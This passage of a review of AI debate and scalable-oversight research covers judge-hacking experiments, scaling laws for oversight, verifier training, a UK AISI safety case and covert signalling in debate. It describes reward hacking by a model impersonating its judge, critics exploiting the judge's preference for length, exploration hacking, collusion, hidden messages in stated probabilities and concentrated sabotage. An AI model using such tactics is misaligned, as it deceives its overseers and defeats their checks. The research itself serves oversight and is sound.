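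Jiang and colleagues tested the method on difficult multiple-choice questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only the questions that exactly one model in the pair got right. The judges were much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
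| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model of each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, eight of them statistically significant. This is a serious challenge to debate. Its judges did no better than choosing between the two models' answers by coin toss. But always trusting the better model in each pair would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, and testing both models on questions with known answers could show which one is better.

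The judge also contributed almost nothing. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Since the final answer was right only 62% of the time, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in about a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap", which can be worse than an unresolved debate because the judge sees no sign of disagreement.

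The experiments don't clearly meet the theorem's requirement for calibration either. Jiang and colleagues report that the models were well calibrated when they chose the right answer and badly when they chose the wrong one, but a model that is always confident would produce the same pattern. Combining both cases gives each model a Brier score between 0.24 and 0.27, about what it would get by always saying 50%. The theorem's proof limits a model's error rate to four times this score, or roughly 100%, so it guarantees nothing here. The models agreed on the truth more often than not, but their stated confidence doesn't explain why.

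The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate also depended on the judge. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about three points worse for stronger ones.

The two methods differ most in how far they trust the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason honestly. They also say that a dishonest model would undermine debate and disagreement resolution to a similar extent, which is doubtful, since their experiments included no dishonest models. If one model is dishonest and persuasive, disagreement resolution lets it talk the honest one out of the right answer before the judge decides, whereas in a debate the honest model has to keep defending its answer. But if both models are honest and only sometimes mistaken, forcing one of them to defend a mistake is wasteful.

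### As the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weak models could supervise much stronger ones. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

A model's general ability may not match its skill at a particular task, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for supervising and for evading supervision. They compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

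In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests a better judge could keep up with more persuasive debaters. In another task, where one model hid malicious behaviour in a program and another looked for it, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

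Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance that supervision succeeds when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points higher than the supervisor's. They allowed supervision to happen in several stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, and every stage has to succeed.

| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden member in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
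| Finding malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other tasks. At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge is therefore barely better than chance, and the estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

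These numbers are extrapolated from simple tasks and depend on the trends continuing. The models were told to mislead the judge but weren't trained to do it, so the success of trained debaters might not stay flat as they become more capable. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, and warn that more advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge.

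## Competition mathematics: training a language model by debate

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win debates about short stories. In August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported training a much more capable model by debate on mathematics problems. When the model only had to convince a weaker judge, it soon learned to fool that judge. Adding an opponent largely prevented this, but the opponent also learned to fool the judge unless the researchers kept its critiques short. A second team found no measurable benefit from making the critic more persuasive. Even successful training would make a system safe only under several further conditions, and a debater that always gives correct answers could still pursue other aims.

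### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model attempts a task many times, a second model judges the attempts, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The method needs no answer key, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking or judge hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent would help. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways:

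- Without a critic, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- In debate, Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions.
- With verified answers, a program compares Alice's final answer with the known one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it shows roughly how well the other methods could do.

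The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. It judged each solution eight times. If a fraction $r$ of the verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of $r$ and Bob received $1-r$, so the game was constant-sum. Unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Bob gained nothing by agreeing with a correct solution.

The researchers knew all the answers but used them only for the third method and to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

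### Tracking the judge

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). As in macro-F1, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of correct and wrong ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}} .$$

It is 1 if the judge is always right, −1 if it is always wrong, and close to 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

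Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 50 of these and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.36. Alice then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts all 60 correct solutions and 38 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.98, although she solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.17.

When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

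| Training method | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

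They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so nobody knows when to stop training.

A difference in training speed weakens the comparison, because slower training could by itself delay judge hacking. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. However, the debaters seem to have settled well before training ended. When the researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training, both improved early on, then stopped, with no clear sign of cycling. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would show how much of the stability came from Bob.

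### Fooling the judge

In one problem, a boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, putting each one on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter. We know only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. How many typing orders are possible after lunch?

Alice, trained without a critic, answered $2^7=128$, since each of the first seven letters may or may not be left. She assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, there are $k+1$ places for letter 9 in the order, plus the case where it is already finished. The correct answer is therefore

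$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704 .$$

Alice's solution went on to include imaginary comments in which Bob and the judge approved her reasoning. One read "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The real judge repeated her argument and accepted it.

By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues found that tricks for convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because one trick can work on every problem.

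The impersonations didn't appear in debate, though Alice still took shortcuts. In one example, she calculated a lower bound for a sum and assumed the sum could reach it. Bob pointed out that it couldn't, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected it.

### Keeping Bob brief

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

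Instructions had little lasting effect on the critic. In one version, it was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because confirming a solution earned it nothing, while a petty objection sometimes won one or two votes.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob doesn't have to be honest. After training, they would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. Their aim is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped both debaters would tell the truth.

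But they were disappointed with Bob even by this standard. Although he often pointed out real mistakes, he also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. The 150-word limit restrains this behaviour, but a subtle error may take more words than that to explain.

The researchers also trained Bob using the correct answers. When rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So Bob can sometimes recognise an error without being able to convince the judge of it, which limits what debate can achieve.

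### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice fooled this judge very quickly. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more, bringing her accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the normal judge. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge, which was already doing well.

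The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the question, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. Her first solutions still improved, perhaps because the exchange led the judge to look at the mathematical details.

To test debaters that start with bad intentions, the researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training, Alice sometimes revealed this instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Alice then learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since an instruction is probably much easier to unlearn than a goal the model acquired in training.

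### Why two other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. When Bob had two turns, he sometimes agreed with Alice at first and then attacked her solution in his final statement.

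Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, explains that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 36% of its verdicts are right, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

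Kenton and colleagues emphasise that Wells and colleagues used problems their model could already mostly solve, and had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model recovering ability it already had. The judge hacking may simply have resulted from long critiques. Wells and colleagues allowed several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues' own Bob behaved in much the same way before they introduced word limits. The judges also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show which factor mattered most.

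Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) asked whether Bob has to improve at all. They didn't train either model. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, and for each solution 50 critiques, and had a judge estimate the probability that the solution was correct. They then calculated what would happen if Alice submitted the best of $n$ randomly drawn solutions, according to the judge. If there are $N$ solutions ranked from worst to best, she submits the one with rank $k$ with probability

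$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top solution's chance of being picked rises from 2% to about 18%. Bob uses the same calculation, with the ranking reversed, to pick the critique that most damages a solution. This is a cheap substitute for training, though with rebuttals it still cost about $500 a question.

The experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed that loss of accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy in any subject. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary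 critiques helped a great deal, while looking for the most damaging critique usually added little.

One programming question shows that a critique can persuade a judge to reject a wrong solution for a wrong reason. A walker starts at the centre of a tree and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the program has to calculate how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. With only two points around the centre, Alice's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and identified no error, and the judge put the chance that her solution was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first point, one back, and three more on average to reach the second.

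These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. The most likely reason is that training optimizes much harder than selecting among 50 solutions does. Selection can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often, whereas training can reinforce a rare trick, such as impersonating the judge, until the model uses it on every question. A fixed critic may be good enough until Alice learns to beat it. Arcadia Alignment also suggests this, and acknowledges that its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

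| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improve | Training | Training | Selection from untrained samples |
| Length of critiques | At most 150 words | Several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Alice's accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose | Rose with a critic |
| Critic's effect on the judge | Kept it reliable for longer | Made it reject correct solutions | Reduced judge hacking in two of three subjects |
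| Does improving the critic help? | Apparently, from preliminary runs | Not tested | No measurable effect |

### Rewarding accurate criticism

Bob's reward doesn't depend on whether his criticisms are true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards its critic for accuracy instead. This critic, the "verifier", reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, ½ or 1. At first, training rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores. But a verifier could earn the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults.

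The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier's ratings were also the measure of quality, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that get high ratings without being better.

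The model that writes proofs must also criticise its own work. Its reward, apart from a check on formatting, is

$$0.76\,s \;+\; 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m ,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism. If the proof is worthless, the model can earn 0.24 by explaining why and nothing by calling it perfect. It earns 1 by writing a correct proof and recognising that it is correct.

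The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human scored 90. This score doesn't show how much it helped to check the criticisms, because the system also generated and refined many proofs for each problem.

The verifier gains nothing when a proof fails, so the training isn't a zero-sum game. It also needs people to score the first proofs and criticisms, while debate is meant to avoid relying on such scores for questions that people can't judge. Later, the researchers automated the scoring by generating several independent criticisms of each proof and giving full marks if none found a valid fault. They report that these scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but a faulty proof would still get full marks if every copy of the verifier overlooked the fault.

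### From good training to a safe system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one based on debate in 2025. It concerns an AI system that does AI research inside an isolated data centre. The system works for about 12 hours, sends out a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four claims:

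1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the system's answers are wrong.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ while the system is in use.
4. That many errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

A training curve that has levelled off is not enough to establish the first claim. It shows only that small changes no longer help the players. A player using a very different strategy might still win, as the programs that beat KataGo did. The evidence that Alice and Bob stopped improving in the DeepMind study has the same limitation.

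A system might also avoid certain strategies on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this could become a problem in training sufficiently capable models. UK AISI doesn't know how to rule it out. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that neither was holding back.

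For the second claim, UK AISI imagines an impossibly long debate that explores every argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge at the end of each branch. A real debate follows only one branch, so the claim requires that the real debate reach the same result as the full one and that this result be right.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these requirements, because they contain an error that the full debate would expose but real debaters can't find. Prover-estimator debate is meant to solve this problem, but only for stable arguments. The DeepMind study doesn't test prover-estimator debate, since Alice and Bob never split a claim into subclaims.

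The second requirement depends on good human input. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. The DeepMind judge, a language model, made a systematic mistake by favoring long critiques, and people have biases too. A debater could also define a word differently in two branches, and no single verdict would reveal this because each judge would see only one branch.

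The third claim allows for a system that behaves well in training and differently afterwards. UK AISI therefore proposes that training never stop. The developers would keep using debates to assess every answer and action, and would regularly update the system on the results.

The fourth claim is why the case covers only low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. Suppose the system takes 5,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotaging the research would take 20 bad actions. The system would average five errors per run. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a run would be less than one in a million. But a scheming system could keep the same average by making no errors in three runs out of four and 20 in the fourth. UK AISI assumes that the system uses its errors in the most harmful way possible, so the argument works only if errors are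 limited in each run as well as on average.

UK AISI says the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both debaters are trying to win. They would therefore start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and rely on training to keep them that way. They hope to do this mainly by not rewarding bad behaviour by mistake. For example, a programming model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

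### Correct answers with other aims

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even if training succeeds and Alice's answers are nearly always correct, she could still pursue other aims through her choice of arguments. For example, if the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, she may have several ways to prove that it is. She could pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause and Bob has no reason to object.

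Holland and colleagues show that Alice can leak a secret in the version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers are random. Because the protocol tolerates small errors in the probabilities she states, she can shift them all slightly up to signal one thing and slightly down to signal the opposite. They prove that shifts of less than $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is about 150 times the plan's sensitivity to such errors, hardly affect the verdict. Over $T$ steps with shifts of size $\Delta$, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until she has revealed the whole secret.

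With a sensitivity of 1, $d$ is 150, so each shift must be smaller than 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If every step would otherwise be a fair coin flip, an observer would need about 5.8 million steps to guess a yes-or-no secret correctly 98% of the time. This is practical only in very long debates, although less sensitive plans would allow larger shifts.

The theorem also measures only how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't show that the judge would notice the signal or change their mind, as the bridge example suggests. It is stronger evidence that debaters could pass secret messages than that they could manipulate the judge.

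Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias over the last $W$ steps, which exposes shifts as small as $1/(d\sqrt W)$. The check has to cover more than 256 steps to catch any shift that Alice could previously make undetected, and checking even one step in this protocol can take millions of human judgments. It also only catches shifts that keep going in the same direction. If Alice alternated between shifting up and down in a prearranged pattern, the average would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

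*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post related to UK AISI's safety case, described the general problem that when many answers are equally good, a misaligned system can keep choosing the ones that serve its own purposes. The post proposed another zero-sum game as a remedy. Bob secretly chooses a category of answers, and then Alice gives her answer. Bob wins only if her answer falls into his category and he can produce one of similar quality outside it. If Alice always favours the same kind of answer, Bob will learn to choose that category, so she has to vary her answers unpredictably.

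Suppose four ways to fix a program earn the same reward, but one of them leaves a security hole that the reward doesn't detect. In equilibrium, Alice picks each fix a quarter of the time. This stops her from leaving the hole every time, but it also pushes an honest Alice, who would never have left it, to do so a quarter of the time. A commenter made essentially this objection. The reply was that harmful answers are usually a very small share of those that earn a high reward, and that the main aim is to stop a system from coordinating many small choices towards one hidden goal.
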